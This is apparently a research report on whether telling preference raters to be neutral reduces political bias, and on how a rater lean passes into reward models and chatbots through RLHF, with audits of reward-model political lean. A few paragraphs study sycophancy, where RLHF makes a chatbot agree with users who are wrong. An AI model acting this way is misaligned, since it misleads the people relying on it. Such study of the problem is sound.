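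This time the researchers tried two instructions. One was to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of oneself as a judge or juror. The other was a procedure that didn't mention fairness. At each step, people were to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if exactly the same methods had produced the opposite result.

Stafford reports that people asked to be fair were as biased as those in the original experiment, while the "consider the opposite" procedure removed the bias completely. A more cautious reading is that the procedure corrected much more of the bias than the request did. It also worked better than the request in a second experiment, on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

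Raters do something similar when they judge how good an argument is, so this is probably the strongest evidence against a bare neutrality instruction. However, the participants had strong opinions, and an average rater may not. A rater's version of the procedure would be to ask, "Would I think this answer was as good if it argued equally well for leaving the minimum wage alone?" The participants judged only a handful of studies, but a rater might judge hundreds of answers, and might ask the question carefully for the first ten comparisons and stop by the fiftieth.

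Uneven scrutiny may explain why sincerely trying to be fair does so little. Edwards and Smith (1996) found that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, look harder for ways to refute them, and judge them weaker. This can feel like being careful, so a rater might find three real flaws in an answer about immigration and not notice that they checked the other answer less closely.

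People are quicker to see bias in their opponents than in their own side. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto, 2018) reports that Democrats who visited a research website thought "biased" described the average Republican much better than the average Democrat, while Republicans thought the reverse. A rater with that view could fully agree with a neutrality instruction but assume it was meant for the other raters.

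### Warning people about a particular bias

Ferrari's *Can Awareness Disrupt Partisan Bias In Policy Evaluation?* describes an experiment that used a more specific warning than a request for fairness. In the experiment, 798 US adults gave their views on eight policies, including the minimum wage. Some were told which party supported each policy. Some also read a short warning that parties sometimes back policies their own voters would reject after more thought, and that relying too much on party endorsements can be misleading.

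When people learned that their party supported a policy, the warning reduced the effect of that information by 13.8 percentage points among Republicans and 6 points among Democrats, though the statistical evidence for Democrats was weaker. In some other conditions, the warning had no significant effect. So a few sentences can reduce a political bias, at least when the bias comes from a label that people can see and decide to discount, but chatbot answers seldom carry such a label.

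If an instruction affects one side more than the other, it can also create a lean that wasn't there before. Take an evenly split pool in which 70% of left-leaning raters and 30% of right-leaning raters choose Answer A. The pool as a whole chooses A half the time. Now suppose an instruction moves right-leaning raters by 14 points, to 44%, and left-leaning raters by 6, to 64%. The gap has halved, from 40 points to 20, but the pool now chooses A 54% of the time. (The shifts are borrowed from Ferrari's results for illustration. The difference between the parties there may be chance, and raters might respond quite differently.)

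Some people may also correct too much. Strack, Schwarz and colleagues (1993) brought certain personality traits to people's minds, then gave them a seemingly unrelated judgement task. Participants' judgements shifted towards those traits. When the researchers reminded people of the earlier task, their judgements shifted away from the traits, which the researchers took as a sign of people correcting for its influence. The experiment wasn't about politics, but a progressive rater who has just read a warning about left-wing bias might similarly mark down good progressive answers. In a mostly left-leaning pool, enough of this would make the data lean right.

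### Asking people to be accurate

The best evidence in favour of instructions comes from surveys about the economy. Supporters of the president's party tend to report better economic conditions than its opponents do, even when the question has a correct numerical answer. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) examined how much of this difference reflected what people really believed.

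They ran experiments in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president, with representative samples of Americans. People estimated figures such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. Some answered as usual, and others were paid $1 or $2 for each correct answer. In 2008 a third group got no money but read an on-screen appeal, which told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that it was "really important that you answer these questions as accurately as you can".

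The researchers measured bias as the percentage of answers with errors that suited the person's own party, minus the percentage with errors in the other direction. Under a Republican president, for example, a Republican who underestimated unemployment made an error that suited their party, as did a Democrat who overestimated it.

Across both years, payment reduced this bias by almost half, from 11.5 points to 6.1. In 2008 the appeal reduced it by about two-thirds, from 9.9 points to 3.4, as much as payment did that year. The estimate for the appeal is imprecise, though, and the true reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 13 points. Prior and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with those of a 2015 study by Bullock and colleagues, which also paid people for correct answers.

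People who read the appeal answered correctly about as often as people who didn't (33.5% against 33.2%). Errors that suited their own party fell from 38.3% to 34.9% of answers, while errors that suited the other party rose from 28.4% to 31.6%. The appeal spread people's errors more evenly between the parties but didn't make people better informed. That would be enough for a company that cares only about political lean, but one that also wants its chatbot to be right needs raters who know the answer or can look it up.

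People with more political knowledge gave the most biased answers under ordinary conditions, and the appeal and the payments affected them the most. Neither affected people who knew little about politics. An instruction may therefore help a company more if its raters are well informed about politics than if it hires whoever signs up.

When the question named President Bush, the effect of the appeal and payments fell by about half. The drop could have been chance, but it is a reason for caution about prompts that name a politician or party.

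### Why the request for accuracy worked better

Lord, Lepper and Preston asked people in their death-penalty study to be unbiased, which apparently reduced bias very little. Prior and colleagues asked people answering economic questions to be accurate, which removed much of the bias. The difference in wording may partly explain the different results, but the tasks also differed. The economic questions had factual answers, and participants could expect to see a score at the end, while the death-penalty study had no right answers to score them against.

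Prior and colleagues think some people treated factual questions as a chance to cheer for their side. A Democrat might have known that unemployment was fairly low and said it was high anyway. Others perhaps didn't know the answer and assumed things must be bad (or good) because a Republican was president. People can control both habits. The appeal seems to have slowed people down, since the median time on the instructions screen rose from 9 seconds to 22, although the appeal also gave them more to read.

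How much an instruction can do depends on how much of the gap is of this controllable kind. As a rough formula,

$$\text{remaining gap} = G \times (1 - d \times c)$$

where *G* is the gap without the instruction, *d* is the share of it that raters could close if they tried, and *c* is the fraction of that share which the instruction gets them to close. If the gap is 40 points, half of it is controllable and the instruction stops 80% of that half, 24 points remain. In a pool that is 80% left-leaning, Answer A would still win about 57% of the time, down from 62%.

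If the estimate for the appeal is right, the appeal removed two-thirds of the bias about the economy, so at least that much was controllable. The request for fairness in the death-penalty study removed little or nothing, so either *d* or *c* must have been close to zero there. Considering the opposite did work, so people evidently could judge more evenly once they had a method, which the request for fairness did not give them.

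Another obstacle for preference raters is that a company may not say what it means by "balanced", so even raters who try hard may apply different standards. For example, two raters who disagree about which sides the immigration debate has can both follow the instruction and still differ in their ratings as much as before.

It is also difficult to check whether raters are being neutral. A company can plant comparisons in which one answer contains a clear factual error and see who misses it, but this doesn't work when two answers are equally accurate, because there is no correct choice. It could look for a pattern over many comparisons, but a rater who always prefers left-leaning answers might have seen comparisons in which those answers were better. If it instead compares raters' choices with those of its own staff, as OpenAI did when it selected contractors, the raters may learn what the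 staff prefer and call that neutral.

Paying raters a fixed amount per comparison can add to the problem. The accuracy appeal may have worked by slowing people down, and raters paid this way earn less per hour when they slow down.

### What to expect from different comparisons

A neutrality instruction should narrow the gap on many kinds of comparison if raters are mostly choosing answers to support their side, but on few if they sincerely see the answers differently. The table shows what each explanation predicts for three pairs of answers about the minimum wage.

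| What the rater has to decide | If the gap is cheering | If the gap is sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Factual: which answer states the current minimum wage correctly? | Narrows a lot | Narrows only if raters can check the figure |
| Definitional: which answer takes a side? | Narrows, as raters stop stretching the definition | Narrows only if the definition settles the case |
| Evaluative: both are accurate, so which is better? | Narrows, but raters may choose almost at random | Hardly changes |

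There may be little gap to remove in factual comparisons. The Dutch and American raters who read explicit political sentences nearly always identified the position correctly, whatever their own ideology. But they were judging what each sentence said, not whether it was true. Gaps are more likely on factual claims that people connect with their party, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces jobs. An instruction to be accurate should help most where the research is clear, and it isn't clear on how the minimum wage affects jobs.

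Comparisons of definitions depend most on the exact wording. Jakobsen and colleagues found hints that a definition can change the size of a gap, and Wessel and colleagues found that it can change everyone's ratings. A company that replaced "prefer the neutral answer" with "prefer the answer that gives both positions equal space" would probably get more consistent choices, though not always more accurate ones.

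It isn't always obvious which row a comparison belongs in. In the study of comments about vaccines, raters split by party on only one question, which asked whose experience a comment described. Stanley and colleagues treat that question as subjective, although it sounds like a matter of reading comprehension and their raters agreed on it more than on any other question overall.

Evaluative comparisons are the hardest case and the most important one for preference data, since "which answer is better?" is the basic question that companies ask. The death-penalty study suggests that just telling raters to be neutral would change little. The PARETO ratings of AI answers offer some hope, because people could prefer an answer that took their side and still rate a balanced one almost as fair. Asking raters "which answer is fairer to both sides?" may do more to narrow the gap than asking which is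 better and telling them to set aside their politics.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by using all three kinds of comparison and dividing raters into three groups. One group would get the neutrality instruction, another would get the same instruction plus a bonus for accuracy on comparisons with a correct answer, and the third would follow the consider-the-opposite procedure. If the bonus narrowed the gap much more than the instruction alone did, raters given only the instruction were still cheering, and closer supervision might help. If only the procedure narrowed the gap on evaluative comparisons, the raters were sincere all along, and sterner wording would not help.

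## How does a lean in the ratings become a lean in the model?

An instruction that narrows the rating gap without closing it leaves some of the raters' politics in the preference data. How much of that reaches the chatbot depends on the political mix of the raters, how the company combines their ratings and how hard it trains the chatbot to earn high scores. Training favours whichever answer scores higher, even by a little, so a small lean in the ratings can become a large one in the chatbot's answers.

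### From the pool to the score

Take a matched pair, meaning a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer of equal quality. A share *w* of the raters lean left, and they choose the left-leaning answer with probability $p_L$. The other raters choose it with probability $p_R$. In the pooled data, the left-leaning answer wins with probability

$$P = w\,p_L + (1 - w)\,p_R$$

and the Bradley-Terry formula, solved for the scores, puts it ahead by

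$$\text{score gap} = \ln\frac{P}{1 - P}$$

Suppose 60% of raters lean left and choose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, while the rest choose it 30% of the time. Then *P* is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54, and the score gap is 0.16. If a neutrality instruction halves the gap between the two groups, so that they choose that answer 60% and 40% of the time, *P* falls to 0.52 and the score gap to 0.08. If the pool is evenly split, *P* is 0.50 and there is no score gap, with or without the instruction.

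These two groups mirror each other, which allows a shortcut:

$$P - 0.5 = (w - 0.5)(p_L - p_R)$$

The lean in the data is the pool's imbalance (how far the left-leaning share exceeds half) multiplied by the rating gap, here 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. A company could lower the 0.54 to 0.52 by halving the rating gap, or by recruiting until left-leaning raters made up 55% of the pool instead of 60%.

Real groups may not mirror each other. In the earlier example, where the instruction affected one side more than the other, an evenly split pool ended up with the same 54% that the 60% pool has here without an instruction.

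In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) work through nearly the same chain, with raters' stress in place of their politics. In one of their examples, stress affects 20% of ratings and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of answer. The pooled probability of choosing it rises from 0.50 to 0.53, which gives a score gap of 0.12. Their numbers are also invented, and nobody has measured the effect in real preference data.

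### From the score to the answers

How far the scores move the chatbot depends on the penalty that keeps it close to the starting model. The strength of that penalty is usually written β (beta). Rafailov and colleagues give the standard result for the best possible trade-off between a high score and a low penalty. The trained chatbot's probability of writing an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling cancels out when we compare two answers:

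$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times e^{\,\text{score gap}/\beta}$$

If the starting model is equally likely to write either answer and β is 0.1, a score gap of 0.16 multiplies the odds of the left-leaning answer by about five. When the chatbot writes one of the two answers, it then writes the left-leaning one about 83% of the time. With the instruction that halves the rating gap, the share is still about 69%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

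| β | No instruction | Rating gap halved | Evenly split pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 52% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 54% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 69% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 83% | 50% |

When β is 1, the chatbot reproduces the raters' split. Smaller values exaggerate the split, and halving β cancels the benefit of halving the rating gap. The same is true of DPO, because it has the same optimum.

The value 0.1 is only an illustration, and its effect depends on the scale of the scores. It is one of three values that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried on two small models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% split among raters would lead the chatbot to write the majority's answer every time. When β is 0.1, an answer that more than 70% of raters prefer appears over 99% of the time. In the pool from the start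 of this report, where 80% of raters lean left, raters prefer the left-leaning answer 62% of the time, and the chatbot would write it 99% of the time. If an instruction halved the rating gap, the chatbot would still write that answer 92% of the time.

The starting model also matters, because it has learned from text with its own political slant. If it wrote the left-leaning answer 70% of the time before this training, the 60% pool would raise that to 92%. If it started at 30%, the same pool would raise that to 68%. A finished chatbot's lean therefore combines the raters' politics with the lean the model already had. If the starting model almost never writes one of the answers, multiplying that answer's odds by five changes little. Xiao and colleagues found that when they drew two answers to a prompt from a Llama 2 model, one was often vastly more probable than the other, perhaps because the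 answers differed in length.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by having the chatbot write several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. If it writes four, each equally likely to lean left or right, at least one leans left 94% of the time. If the answers are otherwise matched, a left-leaning one is then always kept. Halving the rating gap doesn't change this, because only the order of the scores matters.

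The best evidence for this step concerns sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) attribute it to a bias in preference data, which resembles a political lean except that it favours whichever side the user is on. They took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the replies that agreed had the higher average score. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers then made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. The direction of the score difference therefore predicted whether the chatbot became more or less sycophantic, but the experiment didn't trace that difference back to particular raters.

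The average score doesn't always predict which way the chatbot will lean, though. Shapira and colleagues show that when the penalty is weak, a few answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the average. A reward model could score right-leaning answers slightly higher on average and still push the chatbot left if its very highest scores went to left-leaning answers.

### Majority votes and small pools

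Asking several raters to judge each pair and recording only the majority's choice looks like a way to remove errors. It does remove random ones, but it also strengthens a lean. If each of three independent raters has a 54% chance of choosing the left-leaning answer, the chance that at least two of them do is

$$P^3 + 3P^2(1 - P) = 0.56$$

With β at 0.1, the chatbot would write that answer about 92% of the time, up from 83%. A majority vote among five raters would favor the answer 57% of the time, and a vote among a hundred and one would favor it 79% of the time. The majority label doesn't record that nearly half the raters disagreed. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many prominent projects have reduced their ratings to majority labels.

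In public datasets, each pair still usually appears once, with one label, as Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They calculate that when the true split is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes between 28 and 97 ratings of the same pair, depending on the split and the confidence required. Detecting a lean of four points would take about 600, so a company can only hope to find such a lean by looking across many pairs at once.

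A lean can also arise by chance, even if the company recruits without any political slant. Suppose it draws 20 raters from a public that is evenly split. The standard deviation of the left-leaning share is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

so a typical draw misses an even split by 11 points. About half of all such pools would be split 12 to 8 or worse, which is the imbalance in the main example. With 40 raters, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, the typical miss is 8 points. With 1,000 it is 1.6 points, and with β at 0.1 the favoured answer would appear about 56% of the time.

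(The calculation gives every rater the same number of comparisons. If a few people do most of the work, the pool is in effect smaller.)

Collecting more ratings from the same 20 people doesn't fix a lean that arose by chance, because of the design effect. But chance is as likely to tilt a pool right as left, so it could explain why one company's model leans but not why many companies' models would all lean the same way.

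### What weakens the effect

The 83% figure applies only when the two answers are equally good, and few real pairs are. One answer is usually clearer, more accurate or better organised, and a reward model that has learned to reward those qualities will often score it much more than 0.16 points higher. The political lean therefore changes the outcome only when the answers are close in quality, which may not happen often. Suppose the quality difference between the left-leaning and right-leaning answers favours neither side on average but varies across prompts with a standard deviation of one point. The left-leaning answer would then appear about 56% of the time instead of 83%, and after the instruction, 53% instead of 69%.

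Political pairs are also scarce. Shapira and colleagues prove that only mixed pairs, which set one kind of answer against the other, can create a difference in score between the two kinds. If both answers about immigration lean left, the rater's choice gives the reward model no information about which side to favour. If 1% of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts had each produced one mixed political comparison, there would be about 330 ratings. With an underlying rate of 54% for choosing the left-leaning answer, the recorded share would usually fall between 49% and 59% by chance, so the reward model might learn no lean, or one more than twice as large as the raters' actual lean.

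A few lopsided comparisons can also outweigh many close ones, because scores depend on the logarithm of the odds. Suppose left-leaning answers win 56% of the ratings in each of nine mixed pairs but only 5% in a tenth, where the left-leaning answer is terrible. They win 51% overall, yet their average score is slightly below the right-leaning answers' average.

Some developers discard pairs whose two answers have similar scores, and Lin and colleagues trained better reward models by doing this first. Such a filter would probably remove a matched political pair with a score gap of 0.16. It would be more likely to keep pairs with a wider gap, from a pool that leaned heavily one way.

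Developers can also stop training before the chatbot reaches the optimum. If they stop when the odds have moved halfway on a logarithmic scale, the left-leaning answer appears 69% of the time, the same as after halving the rating gap. Xiao and colleagues argue that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't eliminate it, because training still moves the chatbot toward the same optimum.

### How a lean spreads

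Raters see only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so a reward model has to generalise from their ratings, and a lean in those ratings can carry over. Halpern and colleagues describe the model as generalising from rated answers to new answers, from the chosen prompts to other prompts, and from the people hired to everyone who will use the system. Raters who judged answers about the minimum wage could therefore affect what the chatbot writes about rent control, even if nobody rated an answer on that subject.

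Style is one likely way for a lean in the ratings to reach the model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that if the affected ratings consistently favour certain wordings, the reward model may learn to reward them. For example, left-leaning answers in the data might tend to open with the people a policy affects, while right-leaning ones tend to open with its costs. If raters favoured the left-leaning answers, a reward model could learn to prefer openings about the people affected, and apply that preference to a business plan. Whether that counts as a political lean is debatable, but it would have come from the raters' politics.

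A reward model uses one set of internal settings to produce every score, so fitting some comparisons can make it score others wrongly. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, in a simple type of reward model, an answer that every rater preferred can get the lower score. This happens when the settings that best fit the rest of the data rank that pair the wrong way round. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, but it means that the scores on a subject may not match the raters' judgement even when the pool has no rating gap there.

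Raters' politics can affect a model without making it lean if the pool of raters is evenly split. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, since raters may favour answers that match their own beliefs. If left-leaning raters wrote left-leaning prompts, right-leaning raters wrote right-leaning ones, and both groups rewarded agreement, the reward model would learn to favour answers that agree with the user. An audit that averaged over both kinds of prompt would show no lean, even though the chatbot catered to each user's politics.

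### What happens when the model can't see who chose

The pooled formula covers two answers. For more than two, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained in the usual way ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. They call anything that affects a rating but is missing from the model's input, such as a rater's politics, "hidden context". Because the input doesn't distinguish raters by their hidden context, the model merges their views.

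Suppose 60% of the raters lean left and there are three answers about immigration: one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one balanced. Every rater prefers both their own side's answer and the balanced answer to the other side's. When choosing between their own side's answer and the balanced one, 85% choose their own side's.

| Comparison | Left-leaning raters | Right-leaning raters | Whole pool |
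|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning over balanced | 85% | 0% | 51% |
| Left-leaning over right-leaning | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| Balanced over right-leaning | 100% | 15% | 66% |

The left-leaning answer beats both others. But the balanced answer has the highest Borda count, at 57.5%, compared with 55.5% for the left-leaning answer and 37% for the right-leaning one. It scores highest because it does so well against the right-leaning answer. Pooling individual ratings can therefore favour compromise even when most raters are partisan.

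Majority labels would reverse this result. Halpern and colleagues explain that using majority labels turns the method into a different voting rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The left-leaning answer wins both of its contests, so it would come first.

The method of collecting ratings can also matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a later result that the usual method does rank first an answer that beats all the others if only one rater labels each comparison. If the chatbot produced six nearly identical versions of the left-leaning answer and raters compared every pair equally often, those versions would narrowly overtake the balanced answer on Borda count, even though no rater had changed their mind.

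Siththaranjan and colleagues also note that Borda count gives voters a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, a third of the left-leaning raters could falsely mark the balanced answer as worse than the right-leaning one. The balanced answer's count would drop to 47.5%, leaving the left-leaning answer first. A supervisor who was looking for left-wing bias would see these raters choosing a right-leaning answer and might take them for the most even-handed people in the pool. (Raters would need to know a good deal about the other answers and the other raters to do this well, so it is probably more of a risk with organised groups than with ordinary contractors.)

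No single set of scores fits the table exactly. The first and third rows imply that the left-leaning answer should beat the right-leaning one 67% of the time, but it wins only 60%. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes more generally that a formula can describe every individual's choices and still fail to describe the group's. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, say that the reward model represents a "mythical user". *PEBS* (2026) likewise describes fitting an average rater who matches no actual person.

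A model trained on pooled ratings as if they came from one user may not satisfy the real users, because a choice doesn't record how much the rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poorer students, so it learns to leave the grants out. This hurts the poorer students much more than it helps the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the pool's average satisfaction from comparisons alone, no matter how many it has.

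Gölz and colleagues calculated how much satisfaction the usual training can lose in the worst case, and found that an alternative called Nash learning loses less. Nash learning trains the chatbot to write answers that hold up in head-to-head comparisons against any rival, but it doesn't correct for a lean in the pool of raters. Halpern and colleagues note that if one answer beats all the others, this approach puts all its weight on that answer, at least when no penalty limits it. In the example, the chatbot would then always give the left-leaning answer, because a 51% majority prefers it to the balanced one.

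Hidden differences between raters also make a lean hard to diagnose. A pool that chooses the left-leaning answer 54% of the time might be 60% left-leaning, with a 40-point gap between how often left- and right-leaning raters choose that answer, or 80% left-leaning with a 13-point gap. Or there might be no gap, and raters on both sides might find that answer slightly better. A neutrality instruction could help in the first two cases but would have nothing to correct in the third.

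Slightly richer data can separate some of these cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that identifying the different types of rater requires rankings of three or more answers, not just pairwise choices. Halpern and colleagues describe more hopeful results, in which two comparisons from each person are enough under certain conditions. The results differ because their assumptions differ. As a simple example, suppose each rater judges two matched political pairs. If nobody has a political preference, half of the raters will choose the same side both times. In an evenly split pool with the 70% and 30% rates used above, 58% will. The company would have to track which ratings came from the same person, but it wouldn't have to ask anyone how they vote.

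## Do reward models lean politically, and did the raters cause it?

A developer who knows only how often raters chose the left-leaning answer can't tell whether their politics were the reason. An auditor can instead start with a finished reward model. It will score any text, so the auditor can give it thousands of pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same subject, and see which side usually scores higher. The published audits cover open reward models, which anyone can download, but not the private ones behind the leading chatbots.

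### Scoring matched statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) appear to have published the first full audit of this kind in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of statements, matched by topic and as similar as possible in style and length. In one example from MIT News' *Study*, the left-leaning statement is that the government should heavily subsidise health care, and a right-leaning one is that private markets are still the best way to keep it affordable.

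The researchers scored the statements with three reward models that other developers had trained on standard preference datasets. Left-leaning statements scored higher on average in all three. The lean was bigger in the bigger models, but the models also differed in training data and methods, so size may not be the reason.

Fulay and colleagues also estimated how much the gap varied by topic. The table adds their estimate for each topic to the overall estimate. The last column comes from a second experiment, with reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones.

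| Topic | Gap after training on preference data | Gap after training on truth data |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1.37 left | 0.07 left |
| Renewable energy | 0.86 left | 0.11 left |
| Labour unions | 0.67 left | 0.23 left |
| Minimum wage | 0.60 left | 0.01 left |
| LGBTQ+ rights | 0.54 left | 0.12 left |
| Death penalty | 0.48 left | 0.15 right |
| Immigration | 0.35 left | 0.10 left |
| Taxation | 0.13 right | 0.03 right |

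If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.60 on the minimum wage corresponds to raters choosing the left-leaning side about 65% of the time. This is a rough guide because the estimate pools three models that may use different scales. For the same reason, the smaller numbers in the last column don't prove that training on truth produces a smaller lean.

Part of the gap may come from the statements themselves. The researchers checked them by having a small language model classify each one as liberal or conservative. On average, it gave the left-leaning statements an 81% chance of being liberal, but the right-leaning ones only a 65% chance of being conservative. Some of the right-leaning statements made a conservative point in language more typical of the left. GPT-3.5 may also have written one side's case better, and a reward model that favors good writing would then seem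 to have a political lean. The statements are also bare opinions, unlike the replies to users that reward models are trained to score.

The second experiment tested whether the lean came from people's subjective preferences. Fulay and colleagues started with three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models trained only to predict text. They trained these into reward models on four datasets of true and false answers: science questions, facts about people and places, questions likely to elicit common falsehoods, and about 4,000 simple AI-written statements, such as that the British Museum is in London. The datasets contained very little political content (about 2% of one and under 1% of the others), and the researchers removed what they found.

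Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and model size. The lean usually grew with model size, and this time the small and large models were trained on the same data.

Nobody chose between political answers to produce these datasets, so a reward model can evidently acquire a left lean without being influenced by raters' politics. Raters may still have contributed to the lean in the three models trained on preference data.

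### Comparing scores with public opinion

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) asked whose opinions reward models match. Elle had seven open reward models score every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, then converted the scores into percentages, for example 40% for one answer and 60% for another. Elle could then compare these percentages with the answers of people in any of 60 groups, such as supporters of a party or residents of a region.

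Some models matched the public much better than others, but their rankings of which groups they matched best were similar. For political parties, the average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. The pattern Elle reported was more mixed than a simple left lean. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. Supporters of a party outside the main two also ranked high, while people with more extreme ideologies ranked low.

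The method may be partly responsible. If a reward model scores four answers about equally, the method gives each answer a share of about 25%. That distribution is close to the answers of a group whose members disagree, and far from those of a group in which 90% choose the same answer. So committed liberals and committed conservatives could both look poorly represented.

Both audits included the model UltraRM, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. A reward model can score left-leaning statements higher on average without reproducing how liberals fill in a survey. I would give more weight to the matched statements for predicting what a chatbot will learn, because training depends on which of two answers scores higher.

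*(Correction: in the last sentence, read "the matched statements probably deserve more weight" for "I would give more weight to the matched statements".)*

Elle also tried to change the models' opinions by adding text to the prompt, such as telling the model to answer as a woman would. This had very little effect, and most models matched a group better without the added text.

A single average can hide a reward model's biases. A newer audit, Ghazaryan and Dönmez's *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), tested 27 models for stereotypes, safety and moral judgement, though not for party politics. Leading models tended to score text higher when it contradicted stereotypes about race and religion, but also when it confirmed stereotypes about gender and professions. These tendencies could cancel out, leaving an overall bias close to zero. Similarly, a reward model that leaned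 left on climate change and equally far right on taxation would have no lean on average.

The wording of the prompt also greatly affected the scores. In one set of paired stories, a leading model scored the morally acceptable action higher only 39% of the time, but more than 99% of the time when the prompt explained what to look for. Fulay and colleagues reduced this problem by including many differently worded statements on similar topics, but presenting the statements differently might still have produced a larger or smaller lean.

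### Truth, answers and rules

The lean has four likely causes: the raters' politics, the text a model learned from in pretraining, the prompts and answers that developers gave the raters, and a correlation between truth and one side's statements. A neutrality instruction addresses only the first.

The correlation with truth could arise because one side's usual claims fit the research better on some subjects. For example, one question in the truth datasets was about the main cause of recent global warming, and the correct answer was human actions. The researchers tried to remove such questions, but a model might already have learned to associate scientific accuracy with left-leaning positions during pretraining. However, many of the political statements aren't factual claims, and facts alone can't settle issues such as whether the law should require employers to offer paid family leave.

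True statements might also resemble left-leaning ones in style. If false statements and right-leaning statements both used words like "no" and "not" more often, a reward model could learn to give both lower scores. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simpler model that used only runs of up to three words. It showed a similar lean after training on the AI-written facts, but on the other three datasets its results had no clear relationship to the larger models' results. Style could therefore explain one of the four results, but probably not the rest.

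A correlation between political lean and truth would affect human ratings too. A rater who ignored politics and always chose the more accurate answer would still pass the lean on to the reward model. A neutrality instruction couldn't prevent this, and a company that wanted an accurate chatbot might not want to prevent it.

The prompts and answers matter because raters can choose only from what they see. Suppose a chatbot's left-leaning answer is clearly better in 60 of 100 comparisons and its right-leaning answer is better in the other 40. Liberal and conservative raters who judge only quality will all choose the left-leaning answer 60 times, so there is no rating gap between the two groups. But a reward model that can't separate the answers' quality from their politics will score the left-leaning ones about 0.41 higher.

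A company's rules for raters can have a similar effect. One right-leaning statement in the audit was that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Raters of any party who followed a rule against denigrating protected groups might reject it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) makes the stronger claim in its title that a left lean is an unavoidable result of alignment (training a model to behave as people want). If rules about harm were the main cause, the gap should be especially wide on LGBTQ+ rights, but it was slightly narrower there than on the minimum wage and less than half as wide as on climate change.

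Raters' left-leaning politics don't explain the pattern across topics by themselves either. Left-leaning raters should favour left-leaning statements on taxation as well as on climate change, but right-leaning statements on taxation scored slightly higher. The gap on infrastructure was 1.08, three times the gap on immigration, though immigration is surely more divisive. Raters' politics could still have contributed, especially if the preference data had few comparisons about taxes.

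### What reward models inherit from pretraining

A reward model starts out as a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of that model's earlier learning remains in ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

They had a reward model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a reply to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, a model built on Gemma had scored versions of "Love" highest, and one built on Llama had scored versions of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

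The new study used 54 variations of the question and lists of words that psychologists had already sorted by theme. The Llama models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while the Gemma models gave them to words about relationships, such as "friends". The researchers found the same difference in the language models that the reward models were built from.

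These ten models differed in other ways, so Christian and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained reward models from Llama and Gemma on the same comparisons, with the same settings, and measured the difference between them throughout training. The difference was largest at the start, shrank early, and stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. In separate runs with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the difference, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to overcome most of it. Even that many didn't close the gap between either model and a third one built on Qwen. Another team's reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because that team used a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

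Since the Llama and Gemma models learned from identical comparisons, raters can't have caused the difference between them. But the experiment doesn't show that pretraining causes the left lean, because it measured achievement and relationships, not party politics. The researchers also tested words about five moral concerns. Psychologists have found that liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and sanctity. The Llama models scored words about authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma models scored words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, so neither set matches one side of politics.

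Comparing two language models also can't reveal a lean they share, just as the intra-interviewer correlation can't reveal a lean that all interviewers share. If Llama and Gemma had both learned to associate left-leaning positions with good answers, the experiment would not have detected it.

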